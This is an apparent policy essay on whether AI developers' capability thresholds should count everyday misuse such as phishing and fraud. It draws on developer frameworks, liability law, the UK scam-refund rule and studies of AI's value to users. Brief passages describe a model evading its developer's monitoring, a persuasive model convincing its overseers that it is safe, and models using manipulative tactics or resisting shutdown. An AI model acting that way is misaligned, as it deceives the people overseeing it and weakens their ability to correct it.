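Averages are also hard to estimate when harm is heavy-tailed, meaning that the largest events are rare but account for much of the total. Suppose attacks that do $1 million of damage happen once a year on average, and each tenfold increase in damage makes an attack ten times rarer. A $10 million attack then happens once in ten years, and so on up to a $1 trillion attack once in a million years. Each of these seven sizes adds $1 million to the average annual damage, for a total of $7 million. The four sizes from $1 billion upwards contribute more than half of that, yet a fifty-year record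 has about a 95% chance of containing none of them.

Seven thousand frauds a year at $1,000 each cause the same average annual loss as the attacks, $7 million, but we could measure the fraud average from one year of good records. The average for attacks also depends on the largest loss that one attack could cause. If that maximum were $10 billion, the average would fall from $7 million to $5 million, and we could not tell from any record which maximum is right.

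The other difficulty is that some harm cannot be undone. If a bank's fraud controls prove too weak, it can refund customers and tighten the controls. If a government waits for evidence about engineered pathogens before acting, that evidence may come from an outbreak. A needless restriction can be lifted, although the work people would have done in the meantime is lost. This is a reason to act early against catastrophic misuse, even when its estimated average harm is no greater than that of fraud.

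Taken too far, the same reasoning would justify almost any restriction, since one can always imagine a larger disaster. Anderljung and Hazell's third condition partly limits this reasoning, because a restriction that hinders much legitimate use is hard to justify even when the feared harm is large.

### Whether a separate instrument is a weak one

The strongest objection to this view is that, in practice, persuasion now has no threshold that could delay a release, and OpenAI itself decides how hard to look for violations. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology told Goldman and Kahn that it would be troubling if companies gave risks a lower priority just as AI systems were getting closer to posing them. Some members of the European Parliament similarly complained that a draft code of practice for the EU's AI Act made testing for disinformation risks voluntary.

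*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) argues that existing liability rules are structurally inadequate for harm from AI, and that scholars have paid little attention to basic questions such as who is responsible and what compensation would be fair. If banks, police and courts are all slow to act, relying on them to handle everyday misuse could leave most of it unaddressed.

Defenders of separate instruments can reply that a weak instrument should be strengthened, and that a filter that cannot distinguish phishing from marketing is a poor substitute for catching phishers. They can also support using both. Shavell found that combining rules with liability is often better than using either alone, and that the rules can then be less strict because liability also discourages harm. For phishing, this could mean light measures by the developer, such as logging suspicious requests, alongside firm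 duties on banks and more money for investigators.

But Shavell's result holds only if injurers are likely enough to face a lawsuit and have enough assets. Otherwise, liability adds nothing and the rules must be as strict as they would be without it. So the reply works only if someone actually strengthens enforcement. In the $1,000 scam example, the punishment needed to deter the scammer would fall from about $100,000 to about $10,000 if the chance of capture rose from 1% to 10%.

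## The case for counting everyday misuse in the thresholds

A second view is that developers should count everyday misuse when they set capability thresholds, because governments and banks may never strengthen their defences enough to keep up with AI-assisted fraud. Developers would then have to meet obligations before releasing a model likely to cause a large increase in scams or small computer break-ins, as they do now for a model that could help build a weapon.

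### Small losses and large totals

OpenAI's definition of severe harm begins at about $200 billion of economic damage. A disaster of that size with a 1% chance of happening each year has an expected cost of $2 billion a year. If AI added $2 billion a year to fraud losses, the expected cost would be the same, and the harm would be certain.

Americans reported $893 million of AI-related losses to the FBI in 2025. That equals the expected annual loss from a $200 billion disaster that has about a 1 in 224 chance of happening each year. If AI played a part in all the online fraud they reported, the equivalent chance would be about 1 in 11. A developer who believed a model carried either risk would presumably not release it without strong safeguards.

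This comparison overstates what a threshold would catch. The losses involve every company's AI tools, while a threshold applies only to what one new model adds. If a model increased AI-related losses by a tenth, it would add about $89 million a year, equivalent to a chance of about 1 in 2,240. Counting unreported losses would raise that figure. Even if the average losses are equal, people who think an irreversible disaster calls for extra caution may not treat the two risks as equal.

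Still, OpenAI already gives some weight to how often a harm occurs. It associates its High threshold for biology and chemistry with the risk of a rise in the "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks with known weapons. Each attack would be far worse than a fraud, but the company is counting repeated events of a familiar kind.

Fraud fails OpenAI's criteria mainly because its losses build up slowly enough for others to step in. Supporters of counting fraud can reply that a refund doesn't undo the loss. When a bank reimburses a customer who lost $1,000, the bank is $1,000 poorer and the scammer still has the money, so the country's total loss is unchanged. Some victims get no refund. The American limit on a cardholder's losses applies to unauthorised charges, and a victim whom a scammer persuades to send money has usually authorised the payment.

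Under OpenAI's criterion, a loss counts as remediable as long as a feasible remedy exists, so one that banks could prevent but don't still qualifies, however many years it continues. One could argue that a remedy isn't feasible in any useful sense if it has been available for a decade and losses keep growing.

### Thresholds that already cover part of the ground

OpenAI's High threshold for cybersecurity applies to a model that removes existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations. OpenAI says such a model could upset the balance between attackers and defenders by "significantly automating and scaling the volume of existing cyberattacks". These could all be attacks of the kinds criminals already carry out, as long as there were many more of them. The second of the three cyber tiers in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* uses similar language about volume.

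This is the best precedent for counting harm from the volume of misuse, though volume is only part of OpenAI's reasoning. The company also fears that a model with these abilities, acting on its own, could evade OpenAI's monitoring. Unlike ordinary fraud, hacking can also cause a disaster in a single attack.

OpenAI tests whether a model can do the work that currently limits attackers, and the threshold doesn't specify how many extra attacks would be too many. A threshold for fraud could work the same way. For example, talking to hundreds of victims at once takes a lot of labour, so a developer could test whether a model can keep up convincing scam conversations without supervision. That would partly answer the objection that fraud risk is hard to measure, although actual losses would still depend on spam filters and banks.

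A model at the High cyber level needs safeguards against misuse before release and strong security for its files. Before using it widely inside the company, OpenAI must have safeguards against the model itself misbehaving. The framework also requires the company to contribute to better policies and tools for cyberdefence, which helps defenders without limiting users.

The cyber threshold in Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) concerns high-impact attacks and doesn't mention the volume of ordinary ones. But the framework also has a threshold for harmful manipulation. A model reaches it if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes situations as people interact with it, and if the result is additional expected harm at a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. Google calls this threshold exploratory and says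 it may change substantially.

Google lets small losses from separate incidents add up to "expected harm". OpenAI excludes harms that develop slowly enough to remedy, whereas Google includes manipulation and considers how slowly the harm develops when choosing safeguards. Because the harm would spread slowly and society could defend itself, Google advises against security measures that would substantially hinder innovation. These measures protect the model's files from theft and don't affect what a chatbot will answer.

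Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested a model against this threshold. It recruited 610 people online. Of these, 421 talked to a chatbot instructed to persuade them of a position and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Researchers measured each person's opinion before and after, and checked whether they would donate to a related cause or sign a petition.

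On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro changed beliefs and behaviour more than the flashcards did. But it was not significantly more effective than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results were not close to the level at which Google would raise an alert. Google concluded that the model had not reached the threshold.

If a model reached the threshold, Google would have to develop safeguards, test them and write a safety case, which is a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body would have to agree before the model was released. Google lists extra safety training, monitoring, account moderation and user verification among the possible safeguards.

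The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which helps developers comply with the EU's AI Act, also lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers, names it as a primary risk along with cyber offence, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, written partly to follow the Code, describes harmful manipulation as "the strategic distortion of human behavior" and includes influence operations and election interference among its examples.

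OpenAI lists manipulation as a risk but has not yet adopted a firm test for it. The company estimates the severity and probability of the other three risks, but says it is still in the early stages of working out how to assess manipulation. It has not defined detailed tiers for manipulation, and argues that monitoring after release may suit such risks better than evaluations before release. By contrast, xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) assesses harmful manipulation as a dual-use capability, alongside weapons and cybersecurity.

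None of these manipulation provisions clearly covers an ordinary phishing email. Google's threshold concerns a model's effect on the person it is talking to, but if a criminal gets an email from a chatbot and sends it himself, the victim never interacts with the model. A chatbot that talked a pensioner into a fake investment would come much closer to being covered. *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) summarises Google's wider research on manipulation, which includes simulated investment decisions. OpenAI's description for the EU concentrates on politics and public opinion. Counting everyday fraud would therefore require new wording, which could be based on the cyber threshold.

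### Whether a threshold leads to more safeguards

Another argument for inclusion is that developers will put fewer safeguards on abilities they don't assess before release. Under its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI writes a report on what the model can do for each ability with a threshold and, if the model crosses the threshold, a second report on whether the safeguards are adequate. Its board can reverse the leadership's decision on release. OpenAI also commits to publishing information about the results and may bring in outside testers. None of these steps now apply to persuasion.

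Google's experience only partly supports the argument. Without the threshold, Google might never have tested Gemini 3 Pro for manipulation. In these tests, the model used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, but there was no sign that it was more successful. Google said it would keep monitoring this and explore further mitigations.

There is less evidence that the threshold has led to safeguards. Axios' *Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown* (2025) reports that when a reporter asked Google what it was doing to limit the danger, the company replied that it was tracking the ability and had built new evaluations. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) again assesses harmful manipulation, but its chapter on how well misuse safeguards work covers only cyberattacks and weapons.

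Another comparison counts against the argument. In August 2025, researchers found that leading models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic nearly always tried to persuade people on controversial and conspiratorial topics when asked. A follow-up, *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, found that the GPT and Claude models had improved while Gemini had got worse. Yet OpenAI, whose models improved, had removed persuasion from its framework in April 2025, and Google, whose model got worse, added its manipulation threshold that September.

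This doesn't show that thresholds are useless, because the companies differ in many other ways. Google's threshold also depends on how well a model changes minds, while the follow-up is about how readily a model tries to. King notes that Google separately tests its safeguards on dangerous topics such as terrorism. The most likely explanation is that a threshold changes little until a model approaches it, so adding an ability to the thresholds mostly produces measurements at first.

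### Persuasion that prevents its own correction

Those measurements could be valuable if persuasion became dangerous faster than society learned to deal with it. Mowshowitz thinks this could happen. He thinks OpenAI treats persuasion as a mundane and reversible problem, and he doubts it will remain one.

He accepts part of OpenAI's reasoning, agreeing that if people can deal with a harm after it starts, even imperfectly, that is a good reason to leave it out of the framework. But persuasion might be impossible to stop once it was under way, because the people who needed to stop it would have been persuaded not to.

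Mowshowitz's example is the old Critical level for persuasion, which OpenAI deleted in 2025. It described a model whose content could convince almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. Such a model could presumably convince people, and perhaps other AI systems, that it wasn't dangerous. He argues that no society-wide response could cope with this, even with advance warning, and that the problem would begin well below the Critical level. He concludes that developers should track persuasion long before it becomes dangerous.

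Investment fraud already has a mild version of this problem, since a victim who still trusts the scammer has no reason to call the bank. But in ordinary fraud, the scammer hasn't persuaded the bank, the police or the victim's family, so they can intervene. Mowshowitz's scenario requires a model that can persuade them as well as the victim.

His argument is therefore a good reason to measure persuasion and set a threshold for extreme forms of it, but a much weaker reason to limit help with persuasive emails today. OpenAI could add persuasion later, because it reviews its framework at least once a year and has a fast-track procedure for risks that develop quickly. It also says it still studies how persuasive its models are. But it no longer commits to checking each major model against a fixed level for deciding when to act.

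### Counting a harm without refusing requests

Counting everyday misuse in the thresholds means assessing how much a model would add to it and using that assessment in decisions about the model's release. It does not have to mean refusing to help millions of people with emails and code, which would be a great loss to them. Restricting a capability is one possible response, and some restrictions take much less from legitimate users than others. OpenAI states that "reducing risk generally does not require reducing capability" and asks its advisory group to recommend measures that are as targeted and undisruptive as possible.

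Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard hacking challenges, enough to set off Google's alert for cyber risk. It solved none of 13 more realistic challenges from start to finish, so Google DeepMind judged that it remained below the threshold itself. Google released the model with safeguards rather than withholding it or removing its ability to code.

OpenAI accepts monitoring as a safeguard, and it is particularly well suited to harm that builds up over many requests, such as fraud. Suppose a monitor has a 1% chance of detecting each phishing request, independently of the others. A scammer who makes 300 requests then has about a 95% chance of being flagged at least once, while a terrorist who needs a single answer has a 1% chance at the same detection rate. A monitor much too weak to prevent a catastrophe could therefore still limit fraud, if someone acted on its warnings.

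But a threshold requires action as well as measurement. Under OpenAI's rules, the company may release a model that crosses one only if its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. If monitoring caught too few scammers, OpenAI would have to add stricter safeguards, such as refusing requests, or withhold the model. So a developer can promise to avoid refusals only if it is confident that milder measures will be enough, or if it sets a less demanding requirement for safeguards.

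The existing frameworks offer two less demanding ways to count everyday misuse. OpenAI could make fraud a Research Category, which would require it to study how well its models can assist fraud but wouldn't automatically make release depend on the results. Google DeepMind has introduced Tracked Capability Levels for significant but not severe harm, and applies safeguards in proportion. It currently has these levels for weapons and for risks from AI systems escaping human control, and says it may add others. A level for large-scale fraud would fit fairly well.

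Counting everyday misuse in the thresholds might not change much in practice. Both companies consider what other available models can do when deciding how much risk a release adds. Many models can already write a decent phishing email, so a new one that does the same may add little risk, though a model that could run whole scams by itself might add much more.

Monitoring can also harm people who have done nothing wrong. Suppose a monitor wrongly flags one honest message in 10,000, and its errors are independent. A ChatGPT user who sends 108 messages a month, the mid-2025 average, would have about a 12% chance of at least one false flag in a year. If all 700 million weekly users sent that many, about 85 million people would be wrongly flagged. The real number would probably be lower, because such errors tend to recur for the same people. A flag may have no visible effect, but it can also result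 in a stranger reading a private conversation, or contribute to an account being closed.

Closing a scammer's account achieves little if they can open another. OpenAI's examples of safeguards therefore include identity checks strong enough to prevent banned users from returning in large numbers. But the company can't tell which new customers it has banned before, so everyone who signs up would have to prove who they are, including people who lack the right documents and people with good reasons to stay anonymous.

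## The case for leaving capabilities open and defending elsewhere

Identity checks, monitoring and refusals all act at the point where someone gets help from a model. A third view is that the main defence should be elsewhere, even against catastrophic misuse. The argument is that developers can't keep a capability scarce for long, so governments and businesses should concentrate on making attacks fail or do less damage.

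### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, makes this case in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. She accepts that advanced AI could make it much easier to hack a power grid or release an engineered disease, that some people will try, and that a single success could be catastrophic. But she denies that the only answer is nonproliferation, which means keeping such models out of wide circulation indefinitely.

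Toner's main reason is that once someone has reached a given level of ability, the cost of matching it drops steeply, even though the best model of the day keeps getting more expensive to train. She says a task that needs a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop's gaming chip a couple of years later. Suppose the first model that can help a novice make smallpox costs $100 million to build, and the cost then falls tenfold each year. It would be $100,000 after three years and $1,000 after five. A government that began by watching a few companies would end up watching anyone with a good computer. Nuclear weapons have been easier to contain because the amount of enriched uranium a bomb needs has not shrunk in this way.

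Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time before a dangerous ability becomes widely available. It starts when the most advanced models have the ability, or when developers can clearly see it coming. During that time, companies could build the best models into defensive software, and governments could tighten the screening of DNA orders, stockpile protective equipment and help power companies improve their security. Toner offers these ideas as sketches, since she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

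She suggests lengthening the buffer by delaying the spread of an ability or by forecasting it earlier. Suppose hospitals need three years to secure their computers against a new kind of attack, and the ability spreads one year after the first model has it. If the work starts when that model appears, hospitals are exposed for two years. Delaying the spread by a year would cut this to one year, but it would take something away from legitimate users. Forecasting the ability a year earlier would shorten the exposure by the same amount without taking anything from them.

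Toner therefore supports some restrictions, provided they are limited and buy time for defenders. OpenAI's staged release of Astra's most advanced cyber abilities is close to the kind of restriction she supports.

### Defences where attacks happen

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, reach a similar conclusion in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They want the main defences to be where attackers try to use the help they got from AI. Their examples include email filters, stronger computer security and checks on people who buy materials for biological work. They don't object to training models to refuse, which can deter casual wrongdoers, but they don't think it is enough to prevent misuse. Giving a model more information about its users could help it judge their intent, but they argue that this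 would also make personal data easier to steal.

The 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* draws on the history of computer security. For years, anyone has been able to download automated tools that find software flaws on a scale no human could match. Defenders benefited greatly from these tools, partly because they had fuller access than attackers to the systems they were testing. The US government also once restricted exports of encryption software because it would help criminals hide their messages. Courts and later administrations lifted those restrictions, and encryption now protects online banking and shopping.

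The encryption example shows that a restriction can hold back a defence against the crimes it is meant to prevent. It is a weaker guide to a model that can write a working attack, because criminals used encryption to hide their messages, not to carry out their crimes. The flaw-finding tools are a closer comparison, but they helped most where someone had the time and skill to use them. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies often lack that capacity and will be at real risk.

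They also argue that nonproliferation is brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If a technical breakthrough made dangerous models cheap to train, a society that had relied on restrictions would have few other defences.

Bernardi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, are less opposed to restrictions. They expect society to need both restrictions and adaptation, since restrictions get harder to maintain as smaller groups become able to train advanced models. They divide adaptation into three kinds. Avoidance discourages people from using an available capability dangerously, as the threat of prison discourages fraud. Defence blocks or limits the initial harm once someone has misused the capability, as when a bank stops a suspicious payment. Remedy reduces the damage afterwards, for example by refunding the victim. They think some adaptation will happen by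 itself, but that enough of it will require planning and considerable investment.

### The Betamax precedent

The US Supreme Court set a copyright rule for products with both lawful and unlawful uses in *Sony v. Universal* (1984). Film studios had tried to hold Sony responsible for customers who copied programmes with its Betamax video recorder. The court found that selling the recorder did not make Sony liable, because the recorder was "capable of substantial noninfringing uses", such as recording a programme to watch later. *Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Copyright Liability in Cox* (Arnold & Porter, 2026) contrasts this with the later *Grokster* case, in which the court recognised liability for a file-sharing company that had encouraged infringement.

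The court strengthened this protection in March 2026, when it ruled that the internet provider Cox was not liable for its customers' music piracy. According to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment*, even a provider that knows some customers will infringe is now liable only if it induced the infringement or offered a service tailored to it.

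A chatbot that writes emails is like a video recorder in that it has a great many lawful users, and making its developer pay for every misuse could deprive them of it. The ruling already gives AI developers some protection in copyright law. The New York Times dropped its claim that OpenAI was liable for contributing to others' infringement, as the blog ChatGPT Is Eating the World reported in *New York Times abandons contributory infringement claim v. OpenAI* (2026).

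But the rule applies to copyright, and the court borrowed it from patent law. It doesn't determine who is liable for fraud or a biological attack, and it doesn't prevent a legislature from restricting a product or a company from restricting its own products.

A chatbot's developer also has more control than Sony did, because it processes every request and can refuse it, whereas Sony never saw what people recorded. Cox had a continuing relationship with its customers too, but it only carried their traffic, while a chatbot writes the phishing email itself. Publishers Weekly's *SCOTUS's Cox Ruling May Open New Door for Publishers Fighting AI LLMs* makes a similar point about copyright, that a court might see the service as tailored to infringement because developers built these systems to fulfil the user's request. The comparison with Betamax fits open-weight models best, because their developers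 can't see what people do with the files they download.

The most important difference is that the Betamax rule does not weigh benefits against harms. It protects a product with substantial lawful uses even if the product's misuse does more harm than its lawful use does good (a Value Ratio above 1). The rule may be acceptable when the harm is lost royalties, but it would be a poor one for a model that could help start a pandemic.

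### Making banks pay for scams

The UK goes further than the American limit on cardholders' losses. Since 7 October 2024, its banks and other payment firms have had to refund most people whom a scammer tricks into making a bank transfer. This type of scam is called authorised push payment fraud because the victim authorises the payment.

Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the UK's Payment Systems Regulator commissioned, explains how the rule works. The victim's bank must refund up to £85,000 per claim, normally within five business days, and may deduct up to £100. The bank that received the money bears half the cost. Banks can refuse customers who were not careful enough, unless a vulnerability made the scam harder for the customer to resist. The rule doesn't cover international transfers or payments to cryptocurrency exchanges.

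Under the earlier voluntary code, many large banks refunded their own customers, but the receiving bank generally paid nothing, so it had little financial reason to look for mule accounts, which criminals use to collect stolen money. Now a bank whose accounts receive £10 million in refundable scam payments owes about £5 million, so it saves money if it can keep those payments out for less than that. One firm that had not signed the code told Frontier Economics that the rule prompted a review led by its chief executive. The firm then introduced new fraud-detection models, holds on risky payments and clearer warnings, and its losses were about half what it had forecast.

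Across the market, the value of these scams was about 21% lower in the rule's first year than in 2023, a fall of £73 million a year. The five firms that had received the most scam money relative to their total payments cut that rate by 52% to 94%. The five with the lowest rates cut theirs by at most 23%.

This pattern is consistent with the rule working, but doesn't prove it. Firms with unusually high fraud in one period often improve in the next anyway. The rule also applied to every firm at once, leaving no unaffected group for comparison, and a law giving banks more time to hold suspicious payments took effect the same month. But fraud might have grown without the rule, in which case the £73 million understates the rule's effect.

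Frontier Economics also compared the benefits with the costs:

| Effect | £ million a year |
|---|---|
| Fall in scam losses | 73 |
| Banks' extra spending on prevention and administration | −44 to −56 |
| **Net benefit** | **17 to 29** |
| Further fall, if scams not yet reported follow the same trend | 18 |
| Rise in international scams, if the rule caused all of it | −39 |
| **Net benefit including both** | **−4 to 8** |

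The last row matters because downstream defences can displace fraud too. Scammers can move to payments the rule doesn't cover, much as a phisher can move to another chatbot. Some honest customers also face more checks on their payments, although Frontier Economics found little evidence of serious disruption.

The Payment Systems Regulator's latest figures (2026, updated 30 July) cover the rule's first 18 months, to the end of March 2026. Banks returned £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in claims that qualified. They rejected 3% of claims because the customer had not taken enough care, and the regulator sees no sign that people have become much more careless. But nearly a third of all claims did not qualify. Frontier Economics' broader measure, which includes losses outside the rule, shows refunds rising from 54% to 65% of the money lost.

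UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade body, is less positive about prevention. It says that refunds are "not stopping fraud" and that losses rose 19% in 2025. Much of the conflict arises because UK Finance counts a scam when the bank closes the claim, while Frontier Economics counts it when the victim pays. Investment scams can take 18 months to come to light, so many of those in UK Finance's 2025 figures probably happened before the rule began.

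That explanation is less convincing for the newest figures. Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026) reports that UK Finance recorded £316 million of losses to authorised payment scams in the first half of 2026 (coincidentally the same sum as the official refunds). Losses rose 22% from a year earlier, and cases rose 25%. About 69% of cases were purchase scams, which victims usually notice fairly soon because the goods never arrive. Some of the early improvement may therefore have been temporary, although losses could have risen faster without the rule.

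None of these figures separates scams that used AI from those that didn't. This hardly matters to the banks, because they can stop a payment without knowing who or what wrote the message. But they do want others to share the cost of preventing fraud. About 58% of the cases in early 2026 began online, and UK Finance wants technology and telecoms companies to contribute.

### Whether adaptation comes in time

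The main objection to relying on adaptation is that it may come too late for severe harms. The UK rule, for example, was slow to arrive. According to Frontier Economics' technical report, the consumer group Which? made a formal complaint about these scams in September 2016. The voluntary code followed in 2019 and the compulsory rule in 2024, eight years after the complaint. By comparison, Toner's buffer is often about two years, and Kapoor and Narayanan think publicly available models are only months behind the best ones.

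A slow response is more dangerous when the harm can't be undone. Suppose the chance of a successful attack is 1% in each month that society is exposed. The chance of at least one is then about 21% over two years and 11% over one. A restriction that held for only the first of those two years would nearly halve the risk, even if it then failed completely.

The other part of the objection is that potential victims have to pay for their own protection. A hospital would have to pay for better computer security because someone else released a more capable model. The UK rule shows that the law can move such costs, since it shifted some of the losses from victims to banks. But most banks could afford this, and a bank handles every transfer it has to refund. It is harder to find a business in that position for an attack on a hospital or the release of a pathogen.

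Kapoor and Narayanan reply that governments should pay for much of this work, including security testing for hospitals and schools. They admit that the US government has done little so far, because building these defences requires legislation, funding and cooperation among many agencies. They point out that someone planning a biological attack still needs materials, equipment and practical skill after getting an answer from a model. Screening orders for synthetic DNA can therefore stop attackers whether or not they used AI.

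Toner concedes that she doesn't much like our chances if several new threats arrive within a few years, alongside economic and political upheaval. She still prefers to make the most of each buffer, because she expects long-term restrictions to be invasive and ineffective.

Both sides can therefore accept a temporary restriction on a new and dangerous ability. Kapoor and Narayanan agree that limiting access might help in the short run, and they consider voluntary testing before release a fairly mild measure that could give defenders time to prepare. The two sides disagree about what happens next. Kapoor, Narayanan and Toner think a delay is worthwhile only if someone uses it to build defences. For phishing emails, the time to prepare has already passed, so restricting that ability in a new model would give spam filters and banks almost no extra time.

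## What people lose without AI help in writing and coding

Honest users lose something when AI help is restricted, even if the restriction gains defenders little time. How much they lose depends on what the help is worth to them and how well they would manage without it.

### How much AI use is writing and coding

Writing is one of the main uses of ChatGPT. Chatterji and colleagues found that writing, practical guidance and looking for information together account for nearly 80% of conversations. Writing's share is largest at work, where it made up about 40% of messages in July 2025. About 27% of all messages were for work, so writing for work came to about 11% of the total, or some 270 million messages a day. According to OpenAI, the study drew on 1.5 million conversations and tracked consumer use, so it offers little evidence about what people do through their employers' accounts.

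Programming is a small part of ChatGPT use but the largest single use of Claude. Coding made up 35% of use in February 2026, according to The Decoder's report on Anthropic's Economic Index, a regular study of how people use the company's models. eWeek's *Anthropic's AI Usage Study* gives figures from an earlier edition, with coding at 36% on the Claude website and about 44% of traffic through the API, which businesses use to build Claude into their own software. Anthropic (2026) says coding continues to move from the website to the API, where more of the work runs automatically.

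Coding is also a common use of AI at work outside the richest countries. *How People Use ChatGPT: Conversation-Level Evidence from India, Nigeria, Brazil, and Pakistan* (2026) found that personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in each of the four countries, and that coding help was the second most common type of work conversation.

These shares measure how often people ask for help, which is a poor guide to how much the help is worth. Shortening an email with a chatbot might save a minute, while one request to a coding agent might save a day.

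### What people would accept to give up AI

Most chatbot users pay nothing, so economists can't measure a chatbot's value by its price and instead ask how much money people would accept to go without it. Marginal Revolution's *The consumer surplus from AI* (2025) quotes an article by Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson with one of the first estimates of the consumer surplus from generative AI. They put it at about $97 billion for Americans in 2024, compared with roughly $7 billion of US revenue for four leading AI companies. Slides by Collis describe a survey of 2,000 users at the end of 2024, which asked what they would accept to give up all generative AI tools for a month.

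In the later surveys by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, each user accepts or refuses one of seven sums up to $500. The researchers fit a curve to the answers to show the share of users who would refuse each sum. The median value is the sum that half would refuse, and the mean is the area under the curve from zero to $500. They multiply the mean by 12 months and by the number of adult users to get an annual total. In March 2026 this was $124.50 × 12 × 115 million people, or about $172 billion.

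The estimate has risen quickly. The same method gave $116 billion for July 2025, when there were about 99 million users and the mean value was $98. The median rose much faster than the mean, from $3.39 to $11.48, though the paper's text gives a lower starting figure in places. The further rise to $183 billion by July 2026 came from new users, since Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the value per user fell slightly after March.

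These totals depend heavily on the 12% of respondents who refused even $500. The method records exactly $500 for each of them, so they contribute about $60 of the $124.50 mean, nearly half. If they would have wanted $1,000 each, the mean would be $184.50 and the total for March 2026 would be about $255 billion. Nobody knows what they would have accepted, because the survey didn't offer more than $500.

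The surveys have other weaknesses. Nobody lost access or received the money, and people often misjudge what they would do in a hypothetical choice. The respondents came from an online panel, so they may be more enthusiastic about digital tools than other Americans. The question covers only one month, and going without AI for a year could be more than twelve times as bad.

People were asked about losing every AI tool at once, which is the most important limitation for judging restrictions. A user whose chatbot refuses a request can usually try another. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no significant difference in value between users of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, or between people who used one tool and people who used several. They suggest that the tools may be close substitutes for the average user.

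No published figure divides the surplus between writing, coding and other uses. In the March 2026 survey, about 54% of respondents used AI for writing and 40% for technical help such as coding. With other characteristics held constant, those who used it for technical help valued it significantly more than those who did not, while there was no significant difference for writing. This suggests that the average user would lose more without help with code than without help with prose. Help with writing may still be valuable, since people who don't use AI for writing may value it for something else.

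People who write software for a living say AI is worth much more to them. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, and the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI for a month. For someone earning $10,000 a month, that is $2,900, or 23 times the national average. METR considers this weak evidence. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, respondents' salaries were estimated using an AI model, and what workers would give up is a poor measure of a benefit that goes largely to their employers.

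### Trials of writing and coding with AI

Randomised trials compare what people produce with and without AI, rather than relying on survey answers about what it does for them. In the best-known trial of writing, Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang gave short professional writing tasks to 453 college-educated workers in 2023 and let a random half use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group took about 40% less time, and graders rated their work about 18% higher. Weaker writers gained the most. ChatGPT was probably more useful in the trial than it would have been in much everyday work, because the tasks didn't require knowledge of a particular client or office.

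The largest early trial of AI help in coding was a set of three field experiments by Cui and colleagues with 4,867 developers. *One Developer Is All You Need* (2026) names the employers as Microsoft, Accenture and a Fortune 100 company. Developers with an AI assistant completed 26% more tasks, and *Engineering Signals of Human-AI Collaboration in the Agentic Coding Era* (2026) notes that less experienced developers gained more. Senior developers who knew their code well showed little or no measurable gain.

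METR's trial in early 2025 found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding* quotes the design: sixteen developers completed 246 tasks in mature projects they had worked on for an average of five years, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI for each task. The developers believed that AI had made them faster, and METR calculates that they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points. This is a good reason to distrust the self-reported gains in METR's 2026 survey, where the median respondent claimed to work three times as fast.

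That result no longer describes current tools. In August 2025, METR began a second trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. With AI, tasks took 18% less time among the ten developers who had also taken part in the first trial and 4% less among the newcomers (METR, 2026). Both confidence intervals include zero, running from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the newcomers.

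METR thinks the true gain is probably larger, because the trial had trouble finding people willing to work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they might have to do them without AI. One developer completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, so people gave up less money by refusing. The trial therefore missed many of the people and tasks that losing AI would affect most.

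The best recent workplace evidence comes from Microsoft, which gave its engineers two coding agents in early 2026. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) measured output in merged pull requests, which are code changes that colleagues have reviewed and accepted. It used data from engineers who never adopted the agents to predict how many pull requests early adopters would have merged without the agents. The early adopters merged 24% more than predicted (interval 14.5% to 33.7%), and the gain did not clearly fade over four months.

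Engineers chose whether to adopt the agents rather than being randomly assigned to use them, and those with suitable work may have adopted them first. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells one of the two tools. They did check their method by applying it to a date in October 2025 when nothing had happened, and found no effect.

Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools for completing code and answering questions, so the 24% is the gain from adding agents to those tools. It gives a rough idea of the loss if a restriction removed agents but left the older tools. An engineer who had adopted agents and then lost them would merge about 19% less (1 − 1/1.24).

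### Working with a weaker model

Users who fall back to a less capable model lose only the difference in capability between the two. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (METR, 2026) describes a pilot that measured such a difference. METR randomly assigned participants to Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that trains AI models. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that those with Opus 4.6 reached in eight. On this task, someone moved from Fable 5 to Opus 4.6 would have needed about 1.8 times as long.

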